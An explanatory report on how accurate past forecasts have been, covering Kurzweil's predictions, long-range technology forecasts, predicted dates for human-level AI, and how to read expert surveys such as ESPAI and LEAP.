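Kurzweil predicted that phone calls would routinely include high-resolution, three-dimensional images projected by displays at the eye, and every volunteer who judged this prediction gave it a 5. Many phone calls in 2019 did include video, and he would probably have scored well if he had predicted only that. Each further detail made the prediction more impressive but also more likely to be wrong.

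The volunteers disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about the statement that computation is everywhere, "so a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". A scorer who thinks of smartphones will probably say true, while one who thinks of a pupil with no laptop for homework will say false. Both can have their facts right and still disagree about what counts as "everywhere" or "rarely an issue". The average would hide this disagreement. If 36% of scorers said true, 36% said false and the rest couldn't decide, the standard deviation would be 1.7, but the average would be 3, the same as if nobody could decide.

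Over 46% of scorers chose "cannot decide" for the statement that people would by then fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, each with its own wiring. One reader objected that this was blindingly obvious long before 1999, which makes it hard to score as a prediction.

### Why Kurzweil's own score is so much higher

Kurzweil complains, with some justification, that his critics pick out his failures and ignore the rest. One critic listed eight of his more than one hundred predictions, three correct and five false. Armstrong's random ordering avoids this problem, and Kurzweil still scored half of what he had given himself.

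Much of the remaining difference arises because Kurzweil interprets ordinary words generously. He predicted that by 2009 computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He marks this correct, and his evidence includes a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marks this "essentially correct" by counting the phone, camera, music player, headset and desk printer, and by noting that a chip with several cores contains several computers.

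IEEE Spectrum finds that Kurzweil interprets the wording of his predictions strictly or loosely as it suits him. He defends his prediction of displays that project images into the eye by saying that some exist and that he never said they would be common. He did predict that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he insists that they are, although a 2008 market survey expected them to reach only about 6% of the non-memory chip market by 2015.

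One way to catch an overly generous reading of a prediction is to check whether it makes the prediction already true on the day it was made. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie points out that if smartphones and tablets count as disappearance, computers had already disappeared when Kurzweil spoke, since some of his audience probably had smartphones in their pockets.

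Outside scorers can also be unfair. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* notes that they may misunderstand Kurzweil, read him less charitably than he reads himself, or not know how far the latest technology has spread. As an example of how quickly it can spread, Kurzweil writes that dictating to a phone still seemed far off to some observers in November 2009, and a month later a dictation program was the most popular free iPhone app. The commenter suggests showing scorers Kurzweil's evidence and seeing whether they change their marks. That would be a good test of how much ignorance matters, but it wouldn't settle what "common" means.

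### Whether he did better on software

Another reader of Armstrong's post, who had also graded the earlier predictions, thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Armstrong's totals don't separate the predictions by subject, but the individual predictions allow a rough check of this view.

Kurzweil's predictions about interfaces did worst. The volunteers agreed perfectly on five statements for 2019, rating them all false. All five concern virtual reality or projected images. One was that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. Others were that people would use such technology for medical examinations and sex, and would often prefer it to being in the same room. Much of this is one mistake counted several times, because the predictions about how people would use the technology depend on it existing.

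Medicine also went badly. The 1999 book had high hopes for drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply. Kurzweil's formal prediction was only that they would help to reduce cancer, but elsewhere in the book a fictional woman from the future tells him that this was an understatement and that such treatments have ended most forms of cancer as a major killer. He replies that he wasn't willing to predict that. (A scorer has to decide whether her lines count.)

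His hardware predictions were mixed. As he predicted, portable computers became much lighter and thinner, and small devices switched to memory without moving parts. But he expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM planned to start up a machine of that speed in 2012. He expected carbon nanotube chips to be common by 2019, but silicon still had no serious rival that year. Luu argues that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve rather than its cause. Chip engineers already expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and Luu recalls that undergraduate classes covered this at the time.

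The software predictions do look better. Kurzweil said that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Programs that transcribe and translate speech also arrived, and the reader who praised his software record doubts that anyone could have predicted them from the methods in use in 1999. But these programs came into everyday use years later than Kurzweil said they would. He also wrongly predicted that by 2009 software would do the teaching in schools while teachers looked after motivation and well-being. So he was better at predicting what programs would be able to do than when people would rely on them.

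### Wrong, or only late

Kurzweil says he made his predictions by decade, so he counts one that comes true a year or two late as "essentially correct". That standard is reasonable for a general picture of the future, but it is hard to reconcile with his own view that inventors usually fail because of bad timing. Rennie notes that a company that had prepared for widespread speech translation on Kurzweil's schedule could have been in trouble.

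Many more of the predictions might come true with a longer delay. Some readers suggested to Armstrong that most of what Kurzweil predicted for 2009 had happened by 2019, which would make him about ten years too optimistic. Or everything might take twice as long as he expects, in which case his predictions for 2019 would come true in 2039. One reader gave the ten-year delay a 15% chance of being right and the doubled timeline 25%. Armstrong expected no such pattern, just some predictions that were right, some premature and some wrong. He also warned that most of the predictions, once true, stay true. Kurzweil's score should therefore rise over time under almost any theory, and a higher score in 2029 won't by itself show that he had the right schedule.

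A ten-year delay would move Kurzweil's date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2039, while progress at half the speed he predicted, counting from 1999, would move it to 2059.

Kurzweil has kept the same date for human-level AI, but some of his other predicted dates have moved further away over time. In 2001 he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within a decade it would be adding more than a year every year. According to Luu, the true figure at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, which put it 13 years away instead of the original 10.

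### What the record implies for 2029

A hundred predictions sound like a lot of evidence, but Kurzweil's aren't independent. A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post gives an extreme case: someone could make a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would be right or wrong together. If n predictions all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they tell us about as much as this number of independent ones:

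n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 105 predictions provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. The 0.2 is only an illustration, since we can't measure the correlation from a single run of history. But Luu traces most of Kurzweil's errors to one assumption, that growth in nearly every field is exponential or faster, and even a modest correlation greatly reduces the amount of evidence. Neither Kurzweil's many virtual-reality failures nor his successes with portable computers should therefore count as many separate pieces of evidence about his accuracy.

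Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model deserves more trust than his judgement. He did fairly well when he projected trends in computing, but the inflated marks he gave his own predictions suggest that he doesn't learn much from his mistakes. They also tested whether the model would have held if history had gone slightly differently. It fails as a law of all evolution and technology, because a worse Black Death or an early industrial revolution in ancient Greece would have moved the dates, but it does much better as a trend in computing since the mid-twentieth century. However, Kurzweil arrived at 2029 by adding ten years for software, and he based that addition on his judgement rather than on the computing trend.

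Most of the failed predictions were also about which products people would routinely wear, buy and use. A product can fail because it is expensive or because nobody wants it, and neither would stop a laboratory from building human-level AI. Kurzweil's predictions about what programs can do, such as play chess or translate speech, are more relevant, but there are few of them, and each covers a single skill, whereas human-level AI has to cover nearly all human skills. His record is a reason to expect his dates to be too early, but it doesn't show by how much. The abilities of today's AI systems are far better evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive by 2029 than his predictions about consumer products.

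How Kurzweil scores his own predictions matters more directly, because he will probably judge his own 2029 forecast. In a film he was making in 2010, a machine fails the Turing test in 2029, and he loses his bet with Mitch Kapor, but a machine passes in 2033. Kurzweil argues that his vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong by centuries. He would be right against those critics, but many AI researchers now expect human-level AI within decades. If a machine passed in 2033, a forecaster who had said 2035 would have been closer than Kurzweil.

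## Checking how other technology and AI forecasts turned out

Kurzweil's scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well other people forecast over similar periods. They mostly do badly; in one large check of forecasts for ten or more years ahead, about 35% came true near the predicted date. Forecasters have also been badly wrong about AI, in both directions. From the 1960s onwards, people repeatedly predicted human-level AI by dates that passed without it. Since about 2022, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has.

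### Technology forecasts for ten or more years ahead

In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an American consultancy, studied old technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, which wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and managed to check 1,055 of them.

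*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a journal article on the project, tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and time horizon affected accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical trends were more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but numerical trends gave more accurate dates.

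Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether this held over longer periods and for other subjects, so it paid for a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins checked predictions about technology, population, energy and the economy from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. A prediction succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For instance, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

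| How the forecasters worked | Forecasts checked | Successes | Average error if the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Trends described in words | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

All but one of the 61 expert forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND report, so their very poor results may not be typical of experts. The report's contributors expected soldiers to have light rocket weapons by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. This sample also doesn't support the earlier finding that experts are good at predicting which events will happen. Excluding three extreme cases, only 19 of the 58 events that experts predicted had happened, a smaller share than for any other method in the table.

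Mullins's conclusion that every method beats an uninformed guess is too favorable to the experts, who did slightly worse than the 21% Mullins calculated for random guessing. Mullins tested only for strong evidence that a method was worse than guessing, and 58 forecasts were too few to provide it.

Success rates barely varied with how far ahead the forecasts were: 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20. But the allowed margin of error grows with the distance, so a forecast made 30 years ahead can miss by nine years and still count as a success. Mullins also found that predicted dates were too early about as often as too late, but this comparison covers only the 236 events, out of 423, that happened. If somebody predicted a machine for 1990 and it still doesn't exist, the comparison leaves out that forecast, even though it was too early.

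Kurzweil's scores of 42% for 2009 and roughly 24% for 2019 look fairly ordinary beside these figures. But his scorers used different rules from Mullins, so we can't tell from the percentages whether he did better or worse than the 35% average.

The best-known forecasts of that era appeared in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. They listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight technical experts to rate the list. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The best forecasts included pervasive business use of computers, and the worst included human hibernation.

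Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90–95% of the list to come true. Their wording leaves some doubt, but Muehlhauser points to a shorter list of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they gave odds equivalent to a probability between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have considered the 100 main forecasts more than 83% likely. Fewer than half of those came true, which would make Kahn and Wiener hugely overconfident.

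Accuracy varied widely by subject. Albright found that forecasts about computers and communications were about 80% correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were unusually accurate, though their data don't explain why. New Space Economy suggests the reason is that computing has long series of measurements to extrapolate. If so, this only partly helps forecasts of human-level AI, because no measure of AI has an agreed threshold for "human level".

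### Why it is hard to score old forecasts

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* mainly finds that we can't learn much from old forecasts, often because their wording is too vague. One forecast from 1964 was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it's unclear whether a program that plays superb chess and can do nothing else would count. Another was that weather forecasts would become "reliable" between 1972 and 1988. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check.

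Exact wording doesn't always make a forecast easy to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources the checkers found counted people from 15, and the two also disagreed substantially. Other forecasts concerned Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union, which no longer existed by the forecast dates. Mullins judged 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but could establish what had happened for only 57% of them.

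A forecaster's skill may be hard to judge even when the outcomes are clear. Someone who gets half of their predictions right has done well if they were 50% sure of each but badly if they were 90% sure, and most old forecasts don't include a probability. There is also usually no record of what other informed people expected at the time, so it's hard to tell easy predictions from difficult ones. Open Philanthropy also doubts that forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since the people involved in even the most prominent exercises don't seem to have gone back to check the results. Luu found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score, and too few of Buckminster Fuller's clear enough to judge.

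The success rates probably overstate how accurate forecasts are overall. They count only forecasts that give dates and quantities, and the forecasters who make these may well be more careful than those who don't.

### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

The founders of AI made some of the most famous wrong forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Herbert Simon wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *Computation* (1967), Marvin Minsky expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Simon's deadline passed in 1985, and Minsky's had passed by the end of the century.

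Two anecdotes can't show whether other people did better. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the middle, and if a forecaster gave a year a 50% chance, he used that year. If a forecaster predicted only partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

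The predicted dates varied widely, often by fifty years between experts. But predictions that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away were especially common, making up 21 of the 62 by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern.

This evidence shows that experts and non-experts choose similar dates for the arrival of AI. People often cite it as proof that experts know no more than anyone else, but nobody can measure which dates are more accurate until human-level AI exists, and Armstrong and Sotala allow that the experts may be better. The 15 failed forecasts are also weak evidence about the shape of a distribution. They had to be fairly short-range, because a prediction made in 1970 for 2040 couldn't have failed by 2012.

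There are better reasons to distrust the experts. People develop good judgement at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, but human-level AI will arrive only once, perhaps after the forecaster has retired. Experts could compensate by splitting the problem into parts and testing themselves on nearer events. Armstrong and Sotala found that some did, but surprisingly many just reported a feeling.

A popular explanation for the wrong dates, called the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions for which they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Twelve of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. About 17% would have fallen that close by chance if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after. The data therefore give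 little support to the law, though they give some to the older saying that AI is always twenty years away.

### Milestones from the 2016 and 2022 surveys

Forecasts of nearer events can be checked while the forecasters are still working. AI Impacts surveys researchers about human-level AI and about specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander graded their answers with the help of three judges.

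The 352 researchers who answered the 2016 survey did very well. Of the milestones that could be judged by 2023, they dated six too early, six too late, and a few almost exactly right. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. Their only very bad forecast was being 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game *Angry Birds* by 2023.

In 2022 the organisers put the same questions to a new sample of researchers, whose forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones arrived sooner than expected and none later. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five of the nine, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years. Respondents also gave future dates for three things that AI had already done. For example, they expected a program to beat top professionals at poker in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

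None of the 2022 respondents' forecasts could have proved too early by June 2023, because the earliest date they gave for any milestone was 2024. The count of nine forecasts too late and none too early is therefore only weak evidence of bias. Stronger evidence against the forecasts is that eight of the nine milestones arrived before the year by which the typical respondent gave them a 10% chance of arriving. Well-calibrated forecasts for 32 milestones would produce about three arrivals that early in total, spread over many years.

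Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. If people say "six years" whenever a task sounds moderately hard, they will say 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022, and a breakthrough in 2023 will make the first group look much more accurate than the second. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later. That is halfway between keeping the same date and always predicting the same number of years ahead.

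Specialist forecasters had trouble too. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the predicted date for a fairly weak form of general AI started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, rose again by some 15 years and then dropped sharply in April 2022. Metaculus users beat a simple statistical rule on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI, but by a smaller margin than on questions in general.

### Forecasting a single year

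Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined 421 people's forecasts for 2025. Most of these people were early in their careers and interested in AI safety, and half expected HLMI by 2030. All the questions had a deadline at the end of the year, so the results could show both overestimates and underestimates.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
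|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
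| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(OpenAI's o3 model arrived while the survey was open and had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to 72%, so some respondents had less far to extrapolate.)

The test scores were close to the forecasts, except on hacking. Revenue was almost twice as high as expected. This was partly because the starting figure was out of date, but mainly because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple. Public concern grew much less than respondents expected.

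AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that, naively, good forecasts from people who expect HLMI in 2030 suggest that AI is on track for 2030. But respondents who expected HLMI later did about equally well. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive, if one thinks the benchmarks measure most of what matters and the other doesn't, so a year of good benchmark forecasts can't show who is right.

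The AI Futures Project also published the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so twelve months of progress in the scenario took about eighteen months in reality. By July 2026, they had used more data to raise their preliminary estimate to about 75%.

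The accuracy of individual predictions varied. *AI 2027* predicted that SWE-Bench scores would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at either 66% or 104% of the predicted pace. The lower figure uses the originally published curve, which contained an error, and the higher one uses a central run of the forecasting model. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Counting each prediction separately, instead of by category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

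In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, and at 75%, roughly between mid-2027 and late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it would take somewhat longer than this because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. Even if the scenario is right about its first two years, it could be wrong about the third, especially since most of the dramatic changes happen then.

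### Thirty years of mathematics in twenty-one months

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but most other forecasts underestimated it. Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with progress over the previous eighteen months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have proven records of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

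The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025, regularly surveys several hundred experts. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was faster than most of the panel expected. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion in July.

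The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

The researchers expected it to take about 30 years, but it took 21 months, about a seventeenth of that time. Under the 30% rule that Mullins used, the forecast would have counted as a success if it had happened in any year from 2045 to 2063.

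A median date isn't a claim that nothing will happen sooner, however. Suppose a researcher thought AI had the same chance of solving such a problem every year and an even chance of doing so within 30 years. The chance of a solution within t years would then be

1 − 2^(−t/30)

For 21 months, t is 1.75, and the chance is about 4%. That makes the forecast a bad miss, but not an absurd one.

People who answered later, after more progress, were almost as surprised. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The panel's figure for 2027 was only 10%, and Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025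 forecast "pure fantasy".

Armstrong and Sotala had given a good reason in 2012 to think that nobody could date such events. They distinguished *grind*, which needs only enough work and money and is fairly predictable, from *insight*, which needs a new idea. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve such a problem. If human-level AI also depends on insight, they added, dating it is even harder, because nobody knows in advance which ideas are missing.

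By October 2026, however, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems besides Navier–Stokes. The same general advance in AI produced all of these results, so they don't count as hundreds of separate failures by the forecasters. Better models and more computing seem able to produce at least some mathematical insight, so it may be more like grind than people thought. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and making new discoveries.

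### From too early to too late

Part of the change from early to late errors comes from the order in which forecasts fall due. Nobody has built human-level AI, so the only forecasts of it that we can score are those whose dates have passed, and all of them were too early. Someone who said in 1970 that it would take until 2200 may have been much further out than Simon, but we can't mark that forecast wrong yet. When people score forecasts before the due date, as Todd did in October 2026 for several questions about the end of that year, they see the milestones that arrived ahead of schedule first. The late ones show up only afterwards. (Todd thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may yet prove too high.)

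AI progress also sped up. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress then continued on the new trend. He also hadn't fully appreciated that scores on many tests grow at a steady percentage rate. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, a similar advance later will take it from 10% to 20%, and a forecaster who adds only two points will be far too low.

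Forecasts that were still too early in 2026 mostly concerned AI's effects on society. A few respondents to the 2025 survey expected public concern to soar as AI disrupted the job market, but it hardly changed. Any forecast of an economic upheaval by 2026 was also too early, though most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by then. Forecasters have long struggled to predict economies, and only 18% of the economic forecasts that Mullins checked succeeded, the lowest rate of any subject. The forum post *Futurism's Track Record*, which covers many older predictions, similarly suggests that futurists were fairly good at judging what would become feasible, but often too optimistic about dates and poor at foreseeing social consequences.

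Company leaders' forecasts were too early by a different amount, and perhaps for a different reason. By Todd's rule of thumb, something they promised in six months took between six and eighteen. At most, that is a year late, or three times as long as promised. Adding a year to a five-year forecast of human-level AI gives six years, while tripling it gives fifteen, and we can't tell from short-range promises which adjustment to use.

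The same problem prevents us from using past errors to correct today's forecasts. In late 2023, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, about 23 years away. If it had taken a seventeenth of the expected time, as the Millennium problem did, it would have arrived in early 2025, and it didn't. Simon expected a wait of twenty years, but more than sixty have passed, so the wait is at least three times as long as he expected. Multiplying the 23 years by three puts HLMI in the 2090s. Both corrections are based on real forecasts by AI researchers, but they give dates almost seventy years apart.

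Forecasters also learn from their errors. In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066, but by 2022 they expected it in 2037. The new date was still at least ten years too late, but the revision removed about three-quarters of the original error. Anyone who shortens a current forecast because older ones were too long therefore needs to know how much the forecasters have already shortened it.

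## Reading surveys of experts on human-level AI

In October 2023, 1,714 AI researchers each gave three numbers in a survey about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and Grace and colleagues used them to calculate a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. Several steps in that calculation had reasonable alternatives, some of which would move the date by decades. The choice of respondents and the wording of the questions matter at least as much.

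### From three numbers to a date

The 2023 survey was the third Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a series AI Impacts began in 2016. The organisers invited people who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 took part. To keep the survey short, they gave each person only some of the questions. They asked 1,714 people about HLMI, which covers every task, and 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers every occupation.

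The organisers asked half of the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. They asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats gave three points on a curve that shows how one person's probability rises over time.

They filled in the rest of each curve with a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times that has two adjustable numbers. Someone who gives the middle answer to each of the HLMI questions puts the chance at 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. A gamma curve that passes through 50% at 20 years can reach 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at 53, so it fits these answers very well.

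Other respondents' answers fit badly, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years of the survey, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, redid the analysis with curves that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed, so fitting the simpler curves looks crude but harmless.

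Finally, the organisers averaged everybody's curve. If Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t, and there are n respondents, the combined forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published date, 2047, is the year in which the average probability, F(t), reaches 50%. It isn't the average of people's dates, and a typical respondent might choose a different year.

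### What the main surveys found

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. They also used the term high-level machine intelligence, but defined it as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a machine would exist by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

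The newest large exercise is the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI for this wave as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

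- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks;
- it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

(A footnote to the same article has a different version, in which AI beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Nine in ten professionals fall short of the 90th percentile, but that is still some way below the top.)

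| Survey | Target | 50% chance by | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| ESPAI 2016 (352 people) | HLMI | 2061 | 45 |
| | FAOL | 2136 | 120 |
| ESPAI 2022 (738 people) | HLMI | 2060 | 37 |
| | FAOL | 2164 | 142 |
| ESPAI 2023 (2,778 people) | HLMI | 2047 | 24 |
| | FAOL | 2116 | 93 |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | 24 |

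Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave earlier dates than the researchers who answered in 2016 and 2022, but they were forecasting a much easier target. AI would only have to do most professions as well as a typical person, so it wouldn't need to do the hardest jobs or match the best workers.

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in the roughly fifteen months to October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The organisers added four venues in 2023, but researchers from those venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the drop. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance moved much less, from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey.

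The forecast FAOL date moved 28 years later between the first and second surveys, even though AI was improving throughout, and then 48 years earlier in the third. This instability is a reason not to read much into any single FAOL date.

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so opinion seems to have kept moving in the same direction.

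LEAP's date is harder to explain because it is three years later than the one for HLMI. LEAP's AGI should in most respects arrive first, since its definition excludes physical work and allows it to cost five times as much as a person. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress. The later date may be partly due to the panel's makeup, which includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI. The wording of the question probably contributes too.

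### Why "tasks" and "occupations" are 69 years apart

Since occupations consist of tasks, FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, but in all three surveys with published dates the researchers put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI. No individual contradicted themselves, because the organisers gave the two questions to different people, but the group can't be right about both.

Apart from the word "occupation", the questions differed in two ways. One was that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That assumption should make HLMI dates somewhat earlier, but it could produce a 69-year gap only if respondents thought a disaster that halts research was very likely.

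The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it, so they already had a difficult example in mind when they reached FAOL. HLMI respondents weren't asked these questions first, and may have pictured AI doing most things well instead of looking for the task that would take longest to automate.

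If this is what happened, the FAOL respondents took the definition seriously, since automating "every" occupation means waiting for the last one. But they may also have overestimated how long the last one would take, because people easily think of reasons why a particular job is special. Nobody has run an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, such as asking HLMI respondents to name the hardest task before giving a forecast.

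### Asking for years or for probabilities

The other large effect comes from which half of the forecast people have to supply. Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers to the 2023 survey before any curve fitting. These are the median responses:

| What respondents had to give | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
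| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents who were asked for a year gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 20 years. Those who were asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and an even chance within 40. After fitting curves to the answers and averaging them, Grace and colleagues got 17 years from the first question and 34 from the second, and their published figure of 24 years combines the two. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same difference between the two questions.

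It isn't clear which version of the question is closer to what people believe, or whether they had a settled belief before the survey. Someone who sees a form with 10, 20 and 40 years on it may take 40 years as a sensible scale for the problem, while someone given an empty box has to choose their own. However, the 2023 shift towards earlier dates appears in both versions, because even the one that produced later dates gave 34 years, compared with the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

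Grace and colleagues also used a less direct method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If a researcher has spent ten years in an area and thinks it has covered a third of the distance, the rest will take another twenty years at the same speed. The median estimate by this method was 19 years, which is close to the direct forecast for HLMI and far below the 93 years for FAOL. But each estimate covers only one area, and HLMI can't arrive until the slowest area reaches human level.

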